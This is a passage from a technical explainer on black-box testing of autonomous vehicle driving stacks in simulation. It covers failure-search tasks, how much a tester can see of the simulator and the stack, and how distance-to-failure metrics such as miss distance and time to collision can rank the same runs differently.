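# Black-Box Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Distance to Failure as the Only Signal

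## The driving system, the simulator and the search for failures

Black-box testing of an autonomous vehicle runs the vehicle's complete driving software in simulated traffic to find situations in which it fails, without knowledge of how the software works inside. In one restricted form, the tester receives only one number from each simulation, the distance to failure. It measures how close the vehicle came to breaking a stated safety requirement, and is positive when the vehicle stayed safe and zero or below when it failed. The tester must choose each new simulation using only the numbers from earlier ones.

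Most of this work takes place in simulation because a simulated near-collision puts no one at risk. Tests on physical vehicles are also hard to repeat, and Koopman and Wagner (2016) warn in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* that reproducing a test on a real system can be essentially impossible. A mathematical proof of safety would be better than any number of tests, but proofs become much harder to produce as systems grow. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) conclude in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that black-box testing is often the only feasible option for large and complex systems.

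### The driving stack

An automated vehicle's driving stack is the whole of its software. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical stack as a chain of four modules. Perception turns raw sensor data into a list of objects with positions and velocities, and marks the drivable area. Prediction forecasts where those objects will move over the next several seconds. Planning uses the forecast to compute a safe and comfortable trajectory for the car, and control converts that trajectory into commands for steering, throttle and brakes.

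Most current stacks still have this modular form, though the modules increasingly depend on one another, according to Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, 2026). For instance, a forecast of a pedestrian's movements may take the car's own plan into account, and the car then tends to drive more aggressively than it would if the forecast ignored its plan. Ullrich and colleagues argue that checking each module separately is not enough here, since the circular dependence can produce bad driving even when every value passed between modules is permissible. In other stacks, called end-to-end, developers train the whole path from sensors to driving as one learned system. Guan, Liu and colleagues (*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, 2026) note that a failure in such a model can be harder to debug than one in a modular stack. With either design, a tester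 has reason to treat the entire stack as the system under test.

The simulator determines how much of the driving stack runs. CARLA, a widely used open-source simulator, lets testers configure maps, traffic, weather and sensors (*BranchDrive*, 2026), and its simulated sensor data pass through the perception module as real data would. Simplified simulators skip perception and give the stack the true positions of all objects. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches by running 592 scenarios in both a detailed and a simplified simulator, using two driving stacks. The pass-or-fail results matched in 62% to 79% of scenarios, depending on the stack, but both simulators produced a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios, so most of the matches were passes. In a scenario with a crossing pedestrian, the simplified simulator was only 1.8 times faster, even though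 it left out perception.

### Running the stack in a closed loop

A simulator and a driving stack run in a closed loop when the output of each becomes the input of the other. At every time step, the simulator computes what the car's sensors would register, and the stack processes these readings and issues commands. The simulator then moves the car according to its model of vehicle dynamics and moves the other road users. Sorokin and colleagues set CARLA to advance by 0.15 seconds per step, so ten seconds of driving take about 67 steps.

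Open-loop evaluation is simpler. The evaluator replays a recorded human drive and compares the trajectory the stack plans with the one the human drove. Guan and colleagues point out that this method cannot measure whether a stack recovers from its own mistakes, because the stack's output never affects what happens next.

In a closed loop, the car's actions affect what its sensors read next, so a small error can change the rest of the run. If a little sensor noise delays the detection of a pedestrian by one step of 0.15 seconds, a car moving at 25 miles per hour travels another 1.7 metres before it detects them. Every later sensor reading then comes from a different position, the forecast of the pedestrian's path may change, and a planner that would have stopped may compute that the car can pass first. Guan and colleagues describe a further weakness of learned stacks. Once such a system drifts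 away from the driving it learned from, it meets situations that were rare in its training data, and its errors can compound until the car leaves its route or collides. A tester therefore cannot predict the effect of a small change without simulating it.

### A pedestrian at a crosswalk

In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) simulated a car approaching a pedestrian crosswalk on a two-lane road with no other traffic. The car's desired speed was 25 miles per hour (11.17 metres per second). It drove using a modified version of the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following the vehicle ahead. With the modification, the car treated the closest pedestrian in the road as the vehicle ahead and stopped, but it ignored anyone still on the kerb. Koren and colleagues acknowledged that this design was not safe, since their aim was to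 show that a search could expose bad driving.

At every time step in the experiments, the search set the two components of the pedestrian's acceleration and four noise terms that distorted the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. One of the two search methods needed 100 steps to cover the scenario, so it had to choose 600 values for a single pedestrian.

The running example keeps the road and the approach speed and reduces the tester's choices to two numbers: the time $\tau$ at which the pedestrian steps out, in seconds from the start of the run, and the pedestrian's walking speed $v$, in metres per second. The pedestrian walks straight across at constant speed and does not react to the car. *Towards an Ontology for Scenario Definition for the Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (2020) makes the same simplification in its crosswalk test, where the pedestrian walks at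 1 metre per second however close the car is. The tester does not know what driving stack the car contains.

Two parameters are few, but Sorokin and colleagues used only three to test Autoware Mini, a complete driving stack that the University of Tartu runs on a real car, in a pedestrian-crossing scenario: the car's target speed, its distance from the pedestrian when the pedestrian sets off, and the pedestrian's speed. With two parameters, every possible test is a point on a plane, with $\tau$ along one axis and $v$ along the other. The outcome is easy to guess in some regions. A pedestrian who steps out very early and walks briskly clears the road before the car arrives, and one who steps out very late does so after the car has passed. Any failures lie somewhere between these regions, and where exactly depends on how the unknown stack brakes.

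### Scenarios, disturbances, runs and failures

A scenario is the full description of one simulated situation. In *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025), it includes static elements, such as the shape of the road and the traffic signs, and dynamic ones, such as traffic lights and the paths of surrounding vehicles. Disturbances are the parts of a scenario that the tester may vary. The Stanford AI Lab gives sensor noise, the behaviour of other road users and the weather as examples. At the crosswalk, the disturbance is the pair $x = (\tau, v)$, and everything else stays fixed. In general, a disturbance can be a sequence $x = [x_1, \ldots, x_T]$ with one entry per time step, as in the experiments of Koren and colleagues.

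A run is one simulation of the system under test in one scenario. It produces a trajectory $s = [s_1, \ldots, s_T]$, in which each $s_t$ records the state of the simulated world at time $t$, including where the car and the pedestrian are and how fast each is moving. As long as the stack and the rest of the scenario stay the same, only the disturbance can change the outcome, so Corso and colleagues write a run as a function:

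$$s = f(x)$$

The function $f$ includes the driving stack, the vehicle dynamics, the simulated sensors and the closed loop that connects them. A black-box tester can evaluate $f$ at any chosen $x$ but has no formula for it.

This notation assumes that the same disturbance always produces the same trajectory. Simulators often violate this assumption, even though testers can fix the seeds of all random number generators and the physics follows deterministic rules. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) traces the variation to rounding in numerical solvers, artefacts of the physics engine and programs that run concurrently. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that 30 repetitions of an identical simulation gave differing results even without added sensor noise, partly because the software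 components run asynchronously and their computing times vary. *A taxonomy for quality in simulation-based development and testing of automated driving* (2021) describes an intersection scenario that was executed ten times, and in one execution the car left its course and drove in a circle. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Osikowicz and colleagues found a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA to be potentially flaky, meaning that the same test may pass on one execution and fail on the next.

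Koren and colleagues made every random element of their small simulator part of the disturbance, so replaying the same disturbances reproduced the same run exactly. With a full driving stack in a detailed simulator, the tester cannot control timing effects, and the same disturbances may produce a different run. $f(x)$ is therefore an idealisation in that setting, and a careful tester repeats important runs.

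A failure is a run that violates the stated safety requirement $\psi$. We write $f(x) \in \psi$ when the trajectory satisfies the requirement and $f(x) \notin \psi$ when it does not. In the crosswalk example, $\psi$ is the requirement that the car does not hit the pedestrian. Sorokin and colleagues used stricter requirements. In their pedestrian scenario, a run failed if the car came within one metre of the pedestrian while still moving, so a car that crept past at 80 centimetres would fail even though it hit no one. In a scenario where another vehicle cut in, a run failed if the time to collision (the time until impact if both vehicles kept their present motion) dropped below half a second. One failing run is enough to refute a requirement that something must never happen. Corso and colleagues contrast this with requirements that something good must eventually happen, whose violation takes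 a formal argument to establish.

### Three tasks

Testers put three different questions to the function $f$, and Corso and colleagues give a formula for each. Falsification asks for any failure at all:

$$\text{find } x \text{ such that } f(x) \notin \psi$$

At the crosswalk, a single pair $(\tau, v)$ that ends in a collision completes the task. It does not matter whether a real pedestrian would ever walk that way, and a search may well return someone who sprints into the road at the worst possible moment. To exclude such answers, or at least to rank them, the tester needs a model of how often each disturbance occurs in real traffic. This is the probability density $p(x)$, which experts can specify or developers can estimate from recorded data. The second task uses it to find the most likely failure:

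$$\underset{x}{\arg\max}\; p(x) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x) \notin \psi$$

The results of Koren and colleagues show why the ranking is useful. When the pedestrian started two metres from the centre of the car's lane, the search had to turn the pedestrian towards the car to cause a collision. A pedestrian who started four metres away and walked at 1.4 metres per second was hit while behaving almost normally. Both runs answer the falsification question, but an engineer would want to see the second first.

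The third task is to estimate the failure probability, the chance that a run fails when the disturbances come from $p(x)$:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\mathbf{1}\{f(x) \notin \psi\}\right] = \int \mathbf{1}\{f(x) \notin \psi\}\, p(x)\, dx$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, so the integral adds up the probability of every failing disturbance. On the crosswalk map, this is the total probability of the pedestrians inside the failing region. Corso and colleagues consider this the quantity that matters for acceptance and certification. Neither of the other tasks gives this total. Even the most likely failure may sit in a tiny region that contributes almost nothing to it, while thousands of slightly less likely failures elsewhere contribute most of it.

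Falsification ignores likelihood, but estimates of the most likely failure and the failure probability are only as good as $p(x)$. Koren and colleagues assumed that a pedestrian holds a steady course on average, with normally distributed random accelerations, and acknowledged that real behaviour could depend on where the car is and whether the pedestrian is paying attention. If real pedestrians hurry when they notice a car, a model that omits this will misjudge how likely each failure is, however well the search works.

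### Rare failures and the cost of blind sampling

The obvious way to look for failures is to draw disturbances at random from $p(x)$ and run the simulator on each until one causes a failure. This works for an early prototype, which fails often, but Corso and colleagues observe that safety validation often comes late in development, when failures can be extremely rare. By then engineers have fixed the frequent failures, and those that remain need an unusual combination of circumstances.

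If each run fails independently with probability $P_{\text{fail}}$, blind sampling needs $1/P_{\text{fail}}$ runs on average to find the first failure. Sorokin and colleagues needed about 30 seconds for each CARLA run of their pedestrian scenario, including the overhead of their search software. If $P_{\text{fail}}$ were one in a million, a million such runs would take one machine about 349 days, with a 37% chance of finding no failure in that time. Using more machines would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computing, and flaky simulations add to that total. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) notes that CARLA runs take so long that a tester can try only a small fraction of the possible tests, especially when each needs repeating. Rare-event sampling methods can estimate $P_{\text{fail}}$ with far fewer runs, but they also need some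 way to steer towards failures.

Guided searches can appear to do much better. In three hours of CARLA simulation, Sorokin and colleagues averaged 360 runs of the pedestrian scenario and 76 failures. The experimenters chose the ranges of the three variables, and an evolutionary algorithm kept moving the tests towards the dangerous parts of those ranges, so the result does not mean that Autoware Mini hits or nearly hits a fifth of the pedestrians it meets. The result also does not show how many of the failures were due to the guidance, because every method in that comparison used the same kind of search.

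A graded measure alongside the pass-or-fail verdict made the guidance possible. This measure, the distance to failure, distinguishes a run in which the car stops eight metres short of the pedestrian from one in which the bumper clears the pedestrian by ten centimetres, while the verdict is the same for both. At the crosswalk, the simulator computes the full trajectories of the car and the pedestrian and reduces them to one number, such as the smallest gap between them during the run. The tester receives only this number, without the trajectories, the time at which the car braked or the output of the perception module. The number describes a single point on the map of $\tau$ and $v$, so the tester has to run the simulator again to learn whether a pedestrian who stepped out a fifth of a second later would have come closer to being hit.

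## What black-box access allows and forbids

The term "black-box testing" describes what a tester knows about the system under test, not about the simulator. Many testers who use the term can therefore also read the positions of the simulated road users or restart a run from the middle. Few are as restricted as the tester in the crosswalk example, who receives only a single number per run.

### Two meanings of "black box"

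In their survey, Corso and colleagues call a system a black box if its model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. Engineers can describe a white-box system analytically or in a formal language, and a gray-box system lies between the two. A driving stack with published source code can therefore still count as a black box. In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) treated openpilot, Comma AI's open-source driver-assistance system, as a black box. Their search used only one number per run.

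This definition covers only the driving stack. A closed stack rules out mathematical proofs about its internals. A closed simulator is a separate assumption. It means that the search cannot read where the simulated car and pedestrian are, which rules out every search method that uses the state of the simulated world, including some of the most efficient ones.

Computing the distance to failure requires some access to the simulator's internal state. In the crosswalk scenario, it takes the true positions of the car and the pedestrian. The driving stack's own estimates are not enough, because if its perception module misses the pedestrian, there is no estimated position to measure to. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020), which tests software that predicts an aircraft's route, describes the software as a black box and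 the simulator as a gray box. In the paper's general scheme, the search receives the probability of the latest change of state, the miss distance, a flag for a failure and a flag for the end of the run.

The search program receives only a single number, the distance to failure. The program that calculates this distance may belong to the manufacturer, the tester or the simulator's operator.

### One number at the end of a run

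A search can work with one number per run, the distance to failure, by trying disturbances $x$ that are expected to make it smaller. Because the simulator only has to return that number, Corso and colleagues consider this approach a good choice when the simulator's state is unavailable for technical or privacy reasons.

The tester has to fix the whole disturbance before the run starts, and afterwards cannot tell which part of it mattered. This is a minor handicap when there are only $\tau$ and $v$ to choose. But if the pedestrian can either walk or stand still at each of the 67 steps of a ten-second run, there are $2^{67}$, or about $1.5 \times 10^{20}$, possible sequences, and the tester cannot tell from a run that ends 40 centimetres short of a collision which of the 67 choices to change.

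### A signal at each step

If the simulator reports the distance at every step, the tester can see when the danger arose. If the distance shrinks until step 30 and then grows, for example, the tester might try changing what the pedestrian did before step 30.

A tester who sees the gap at each step can also stop some runs early, while one who receives only the final number has to complete every run. The smallest gap so far is an upper limit on the smallest gap of the whole run, so a collision at step 20 is enough to establish a failure. To rule out a failure early, the tester also needs a lower limit, which depends on how quickly the car and the pedestrian could still approach each other. Las Vegas tree search reports a failure as soon as the upper limit falls below the safety threshold, and abandons a scenario as soon as the lower limit rises above it.

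*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) uses information from inside the run to find near misses. Its tool, Foresee, computes possible future states of the car while it drives, then tries small variations of the scenario around each near miss. In CARLA, it exposed about 2.3 times as many failures as a random approach and 38% more than an existing failure predictor. The comparison with random testing does not isolate the value of the extra information, because a search guided by only one number per run might also have beaten random testing.

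### Control of the random seed

Simulators produce random disturbances with a pseudorandom number generator, whose output depends entirely on a starting value called the seed. A tester who can set the seed at every step can reproduce a sequence of disturbances without knowing what they are. Moss and colleagues represented each simulated situation by the list of seeds that led to it. A search can then keep the first 40 seeds of a promising run and try new ones after that. If the simulator makes random choices that the tester cannot control, the tester cannot reliably return to the same situation.

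The Stanford AI Lab describes how Lee and colleagues found failures of an aircraft collision avoidance system by controlling the seed, without access to the simulator's state. It suggests this arrangement for organisations that do not want to reveal anything about how their system works. However, neighbouring seeds produce unrelated behaviour, so a tester cannot make a pedestrian walk slightly faster by raising the seed slightly, and can only draw new seeds and keep the ones that help.

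Seed control does not require a signal at each step. Moss and colleagues judged that running their route predictor on partial flight plans would take too much computation, so their search chose a seed for each waypoint and received the miss distance only at the end.

### The simulator's state and restarts

A search that can read the simulator's state can trigger a disturbance based on the situation, for instance by having the pedestrian step out when the car is 15 metres away. A search without this access has to specify a time instead, so the pedestrian will step out too early if the car arrives late.

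Access to the state also lets a search explore systematically. The rapidly exploring random tree, a method from robot path planning, keeps a tree of the situations it has reached. It picks a random target situation and finds the nearest one in the tree. From there it simulates one step with a disturbance that leads towards the target, and adds the result to the tree. The tree spreads into unexplored situations, and the tester can measure how much of the state space it has covered.

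The method takes the least computation when the simulator can restart from any situation in the tree. Trying ten different endings from step 60 of a 67-step run takes 70 simulated steps with restarts, but 670 if each run has to be replayed from the beginning.

Restarting is harder with a real driving stack than with a simple driver model. A simulator can put the car and the pedestrian back where they were at step 60, but the stack may have built up its estimate of the pedestrian's speed from earlier sensor readings. Unless the tester can also save and restore that memory, which a closed stack may not allow, the restarted stack may brake differently.

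### Dynamic programming with scene decomposition

*Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) shows how much a search can gain from the simulator's state. The simulated car had to turn left onto a two-lane road where the other vehicles had right of way. At each step, another vehicle could brake or accelerate unexpectedly, switch its turn signal or change whether it would turn. Including "no disturbance", there were seven options, and the researchers gave each a probability, from 0.976 for no disturbance down to 0.001 for switching the signal.

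Their method computes $v(s_t)$, the probability that a run now in state $s_t$ will end in a collision. It works backwards from the end of the run, which is what makes it dynamic programming:

$$v(s_t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_t \text{ is a collision} \\ 0 & \text{if the run has ended safely} \\ \sum_{x_t} p(x_t \mid s_t)\, v(s_{t+1}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is the state that follows when disturbance $x_t$ occurs in state $s_t$. The search then draws its disturbances with the probability

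$$\pi(x_t \mid s_t) = \frac{p(x_t \mid s_t)\, v(s_{t+1})}{v(s_t)}$$

This formula favours disturbances that lead towards a collision. Suppose a misleading turn signal has probability 0.001 and leads to a state with a 50% chance of collision, while all other disturbances lead to states with a 0.01% chance. The search will choose the misleading signal about 83% of the time.

When we multiply these probabilities over a run that ends in a collision, the values of $v$ cancel except for the first and last. The last is 1, so the product is the run's natural probability divided by $v(s_1)$, the chance of a collision from the starting state. With exact values of $v$, the search would therefore produce only failures, each as often as it occurs among failures under the assumed traffic model. One number per run is not enough for this calculation, because it needs a value of $v$ for every state along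 the way.

The difficulty is the number of states. The researchers divided position and speed into 15 values each, and with two lanes and a turn signal that is on or off, each vehicle had 900 states. Two vehicles have 810,000 joint states, which is manageable, but five have about 590 trillion. The researchers therefore split the five-vehicle scene into four pairs, each with the car under test and one other vehicle, and solved each pair separately. A neural network trained on runs of the full scene then combined the four solutions into an average, weighted according to the current situation. Because the pairs leave out interactions among the other vehicles, the average also included an estimate that the network learned from scratch.

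Both experiments used approximate values of $v$, and most runs still ended safely. In the two-vehicle scene, 16.7% of runs ended in a collision, compared with 0.8% when the researchers drew disturbances at their natural rates. In the five-vehicle scene, 22.2% did, compared with 0.11% under natural sampling. Drawing all disturbances with equal probability also produced more collisions than natural sampling, 3.3% in the five-vehicle scene, but those collisions relied on far less likely behaviour. In one failure the new method found, a car signalled a turn but drove straight on, and the car under test pulled out in front of it.

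These percentages measure how productive the search was, not how often the car would crash. They also leave out the computation needed to find $v$ beforehand. Starting from every state of a single pair and trying all seven disturbances once would take about 5.7 million one-step simulations. That was feasible because the car under test was a set of driving rules in a simple simulator, and its next action depended only on the current state. A full driving stack that keeps earlier sensor readings in memory does not meet that condition. The researchers also allowed only one of the other vehicles to act at each step, which cut the options from 2,401 to 28 but excluded any failure that needs two drivers to err at the same moment.

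### Signals and gradients from inside the stack

A tester who can read the signals between modules can look for the cause of a failure as well as the failure itself. The survey by Corso and colleagues describes a gray-box method, due to Dreossi and colleagues, for systems with a learned perception module. The tester first replaces this module with one that classifies everything correctly, then with one that performs as badly as possible. At the crosswalk, some pedestrians would be safe with perfect perception but hit with the worst perception. Perception errors decide the outcome only for these pedestrians, so the tester concentrates on them and searches for images that would cause the real module to make such errors. A tester without access to the module could not replace it and would have to search all pedestrians and images together.

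Gradients give the rate at which the distance changes with each part of the disturbance, so a search could use them to choose which direction to move. But computing them exactly requires a differentiable model of everything between the disturbance and the distance, including the stack.

### The case for black-box testing

Norden and colleagues argue that black-box testing preserves the integrity of the system. They say that separate component tests do not add up to the risk of the whole, and that inserting test equipment between modules can change how the system fails. One of their findings supports this. In a simulated highway run, direct sunlight blinded openpilot's camera, and the perception module correctly output high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead. The planning module was not cautious enough in response, and openpilot accelerated into the other car. Neither module failed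 badly on its own, so testing either one separately could have missed the problem.

This is a good reason to run the whole stack, but a tester can do that and still record its internal signals. The integrity of the test also depends on how much the stack must change to run in a simulator. Norden and colleagues had to make openpilot use the simulator's clock, run its control components in a fixed order and do without radar, and they acknowledge that a car with radar might have avoided some of the crashes. The fixed order made runs more repeatable, but it could also hide failures that depend on timing. A black-box test therefore examines an adapted system, and its results apply to the real car only to the extent that the adaptations do not change how the system behaves.

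The second argument is that black-box testing protects trade secrets. An outside tester needs no design documents, and Norden and colleagues expect this to make manufacturers more willing to cooperate with regulators. The protection is real, but the tester may have to trust the manufacturer's results. If the manufacturer runs the simulator and sends back only distances, the tester cannot tell from a reported 1.2 metres whether the manufacturer ran the requested scenario or computed the distance correctly. Recorded positions would let the tester check this, but would also reveal more about how the car drives. If the tester runs the simulator instead, the manufacturer has to hand over a working copy of the stack.

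Secrecy cannot be the main reason developers use black-box methods on their own systems. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), a study of practitioners, found that 65% of those who tested end-to-end systems used black-box methods and 50% used gray-box methods, while none reported white-box testing. The study's explanation is that the workings of large neural networks are not directly accessible.

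That difficulty is behind the third argument, that black-box testing scales to large neural networks. Formal methods can prove properties of small networks, but Norden and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard for most modern designs, so no known method avoids an explosive growth in computing time in the worst case. A black-box tester only has to run the network. According to the Stanford AI Lab, this approach gives up formal guarantees to gain scalability. It scales well with the size of the network, since a larger network just makes each run slower. It scales poorly with the length of the scenario, because every additional step at which the pedestrian can walk or stop doubles the number of possible walks.

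The most serious objection to black-box testing is that it reveals little about why the system failed. Norden and colleagues grouped openpilot's failures by the conditions of each run, such as weather and relative speed, which requires no access to the stack. The pattern suggested a fault in the perception module. Only openpilot's debug output showed that planning was also at fault in the sunlight case. Without that output, an engineer might have spent months improving the camera software without fixing the planner.

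Black-box testers can recover part of this information through differential testing, which runs two systems on the same input and compares the results. Suppose the stack under test hits a pedestrian, and the tester reruns the scenario with a car that brakes at the physical limit. If that car also hits the pedestrian, the scenario was impossible to pass. Otherwise, the stack could have done better. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (2025) presents AIProbe, a tool that separates system errors from environment errors without access to the system's internal model. An engineer can learn from such a comparison whether the system needs fixing, but not which module is at fault.

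### Outside assessment under the 2026 UN rules

The Stanford AI Lab expects black-box methods to be useful to third parties who assess a system for regulators. How far these assessors can use such methods depends on the access the rules provide. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have audited safety management systems, show that their virtual test tools are credible, and demonstrate through simulation, track tests and road trials that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Each vehicle must also record safety-relevant data and keep it available for oversight.

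WAM reports that the rules take effect roughly a month after the vote, but The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that a UN official told the news agency AFP he expected January 2027. One of the two international agreements that now contain the rules allows a vehicle produced in one member country to be sold in the others without further checks, so the access one country's assessors have affects the other countries.

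The co-chair of the group that drafted the rules said in March 2026 that they rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass-or-fail criteria, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The rules therefore emphasize evidence that the manufacturer produces and others examine. WAM's account doesn't mention any duty to let outside assessors run the driving stack in a simulator they choose, which an independent black-box search would need. A manufacturer could still run such a search itself and include the results in its safety case. An assessor would then have to judge whether the simulator was credible, and check who chose the scenarios and how the manufacturer computed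 the distance to failure.

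## How distance to failure is computed

The program that reduces a run to one number can use many formulas. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) reviews a wide range of them for measuring how dangerous a traffic situation is. Two reasonable formulas can give different answers about which of two runs came closer to failure.

### The sign and the order

Let $d(s)$ be the number computed from the trajectory $s$. To deserve the name "distance to failure", its sign must agree with the safety requirement $\psi$:

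$$d(s) > 0 \iff s \in \psi$$

Corso and colleagues state this condition with a threshold $\epsilon$, so that a run is safe exactly when its value is at least $\epsilon$. Subtracting $\epsilon$ from the value moves the boundary to zero. A run exactly on the boundary is then safe under their definition but a failure under the one used here, which otherwise matches theirs.

Some plausible measures do not meet this condition. Norden and colleagues mention the negative of the strongest acceleration during a run as a simple measure of safety. But a car that fails to notice a pedestrian does not brake, so this measure shows no danger until the moment of impact.

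Among safe runs, more dangerous ones should also receive smaller values. A pass-or-fail verdict written as $+1$ or $-1$ has the right sign but gives every safe run the same value, so it cannot guide a search.

A tester can check the sign of the distance against the requirement, but has no similar check for how the distance ranks runs. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* defines the validity of a measure as how closely it represents the actual probability and severity of an accident, and the simulator records neither for a run that ended safely. Whoever chooses the formula therefore has to decide what makes one safe run more dangerous than another.

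### Miss distance

The simplest measure is the smallest gap between the car and the pedestrian during the run. If $p_{\text{car}}(t)$ and $p_{\text{ped}}(t)$ are the positions of their centres, the miss distance between centres is

$$d_{\text{centre}}(s) = \min_t \lVert p_{\text{car}}(t) - p_{\text{ped}}(t) \rVert$$

The distance between the centres of the car and the pedestrian, minus a fixed threshold, is easy to compute, but no threshold gives the right sign in every case. Suppose the car is 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, and the pedestrian is a circle half a metre across. The centres are 2.5 metres apart when the middle of the front bumper touches the pedestrian, but only 1.15 metres apart when the middle of the car's side does. With a threshold of 2.5 metres, a pedestrian standing a metre from the middle of the car's side counts as hit. With a threshold of 1.15 metres, a pedestrian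 struck head-on counts as missed if the simulation stops at impact.

Measuring between outlines avoids this problem. If $C_t$ is the area the car covers at time $t$ and $P_t$ is the area the pedestrian covers, then

$$d_{\text{outline}}(s) = \min_t \; \min_{a \in C_t,\, b \in P_t} \lVert a - b \rVert$$

This number is zero when the car and the pedestrian touch or overlap and positive otherwise, so its sign correctly indicates whether the car has met the requirement not to hit the pedestrian. It is the same for every collision, whatever the speed of impact.

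The simulator computes positions only at its time steps. At its approach speed, the car moves 1.7 metres per step, and its closest approach may occur between two steps. The recorded minimum distance can therefore be larger than the true minimum, but never smaller.

### Time to collision

Miss distance ignores speed. Time to collision includes it by asking how long the two parties would take to collide if they continued as they are. In *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, it is the shortest time $h$ after which the predicted gap closes:

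$$\text{TTC}(t) = \min\{h \geq 0 : \hat{g}_t(h) = 0\}$$

Here $\hat{g}_t(h)$ is the gap predicted at time $t$ for $h$ seconds later. If the predicted paths never bring the two together, the value is infinite. When a car drives straight at a stationary object, the formula reduces to the gap divided by the speed.

Norden and colleagues used this measure to test openpilot on a simulated highway. At every time step, they computed how long the rectangle around openpilot's car would take to intersect the rectangle around each of the other vehicles if both vehicles kept their current velocities. A run's result was the smallest of these times across all time steps and vehicles. They counted a run as a failure if its result was below 0.1 seconds, so failures include some extremely close calls without a crash. To fit the convention used here, we would subtract 0.1 from their result.

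Time to collision works well when one vehicle follows another, but *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* describes it as much less valid at intersections. Suppose a pedestrian at the crosswalk, walking at 1.4 metres per second, leaves the car's path 0.3 seconds before the car gets there, and the car never slows from 11.17 metres per second. The car misses the pedestrian by about 40 centimetres. Because neither changes speed, the prediction is correct at every step and never includes a collision. The time to collision is therefore infinite for the whole run, the same as it would be with no pedestrian.

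Two related measures handle this case better. The distance of closest encounter is the smallest predicted gap, which would be about 40 centimetres here from the moment the pedestrian sets off. Post-encroachment time is the time between the pedestrian leaving the area where the paths cross and the car entering it, which is 0.3 seconds here. It needs no prediction, but it is undefined if the car stops before entering the area.

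### Required deceleration

A third measure is how hard the car would have to brake to avoid a collision. For a car at speed $v$ and an obstacle standing still at a gap $g$, the required deceleration is

$$b_{\text{req}} = \frac{v^2}{2g}$$

If the vehicle ahead moves at a steady but lower speed, the difference between the two speeds replaces $v$. If the brakes can achieve at most $b_{\max}$, a possible distance to failure is $b_{\max} - \max_t b_{\text{req}}(t)$. It reaches zero when only maximum braking can still prevent a collision.

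This number becomes negative just before any impact, because the gap approaches zero while the car is still moving, so the required deceleration exceeds any limit. It can also become negative when there is no collision, because the car may swerve or the pedestrian may get out of the way in time.

The required deceleration at a single moment is how hard the car would have to brake to avoid a collision, but the driving stack may not brake that hard. Kim, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SafePlanner*, tested Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving stack, and found a run in which it hit a stopped vehicle. Apollo reliably detected the vehicle at about 20 metres, and the car could stop in about 6.5 metres at its maximum deceleration of 6 metres per second squared. These figures imply a speed of 8.8 metres per second and a required deceleration of just under 2 metres per second squared, about a third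 of the maximum. Apollo still crashed, because its path optimisation prioritised comfort and prevented full braking.

### Two runs at the crosswalk

In two example runs, the pedestrian walks at 1 metre per second and needs 2.3 seconds to cross the car's path. In the slow run, the car has slowed to 2 metres per second when the pedestrian steps into its path 2.5 metres ahead. It brakes gently, at 1 metre per second squared, and stops half a metre short while the pedestrian passes. In the fast run, the car is travelling at 11.17 metres per second when the pedestrian steps out 9.8 metres ahead. It immediately brakes at 8 metres per second squared and stops 2 metres short.

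While a car brakes at a constant rate $b$ and is going to stop at a gap $g_0$, its gap at speed $v$ is $g_0 + v^2/(2b)$. Dividing by the speed gives the time to collision:

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{g_0}{v} + \frac{v}{2b}$$

This reaches its minimum of $\sqrt{2g_0/b}$ when $v = \sqrt{2bg_0}$. The minimum is $\sqrt{2 \times 0.5 / 1} = 1.0$ seconds in the slow run and $\sqrt{2 \times 2 / 8} \approx 0.71$ seconds in the fast run. The required deceleration is highest at the start of both runs.

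| | Slow run | Fast run |
|---|---|---|
| Miss distance between outlines | 0.5 m | 2.0 m |
| Smallest time to collision | 1.0 s | 0.71 s |
| Highest required deceleration | 0.8 m/s² | 6.4 m/s² |

The slow run came closer to failure as measured by miss distance, but the fast run came closer as measured by time to collision and required deceleration. A search guided by miss distance would therefore look for more runs like the slow one, and a search guided by time to collision for more like the fast one.

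The right order depends on what might have gone differently. If both cars had braked 0.2 seconds later, the fast car would have travelled another 2.2 metres before braking and hit the pedestrian, while the slow car would still have stopped 10 centimetres short. If the pedestrian had instead crossed 60 centimetres closer to each car, with the same braking, the slow car would have hit the pedestrian and the fast one would not. A tester who worries about late detection has reason to prefer time to collision here.

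### Requirements in temporal logic

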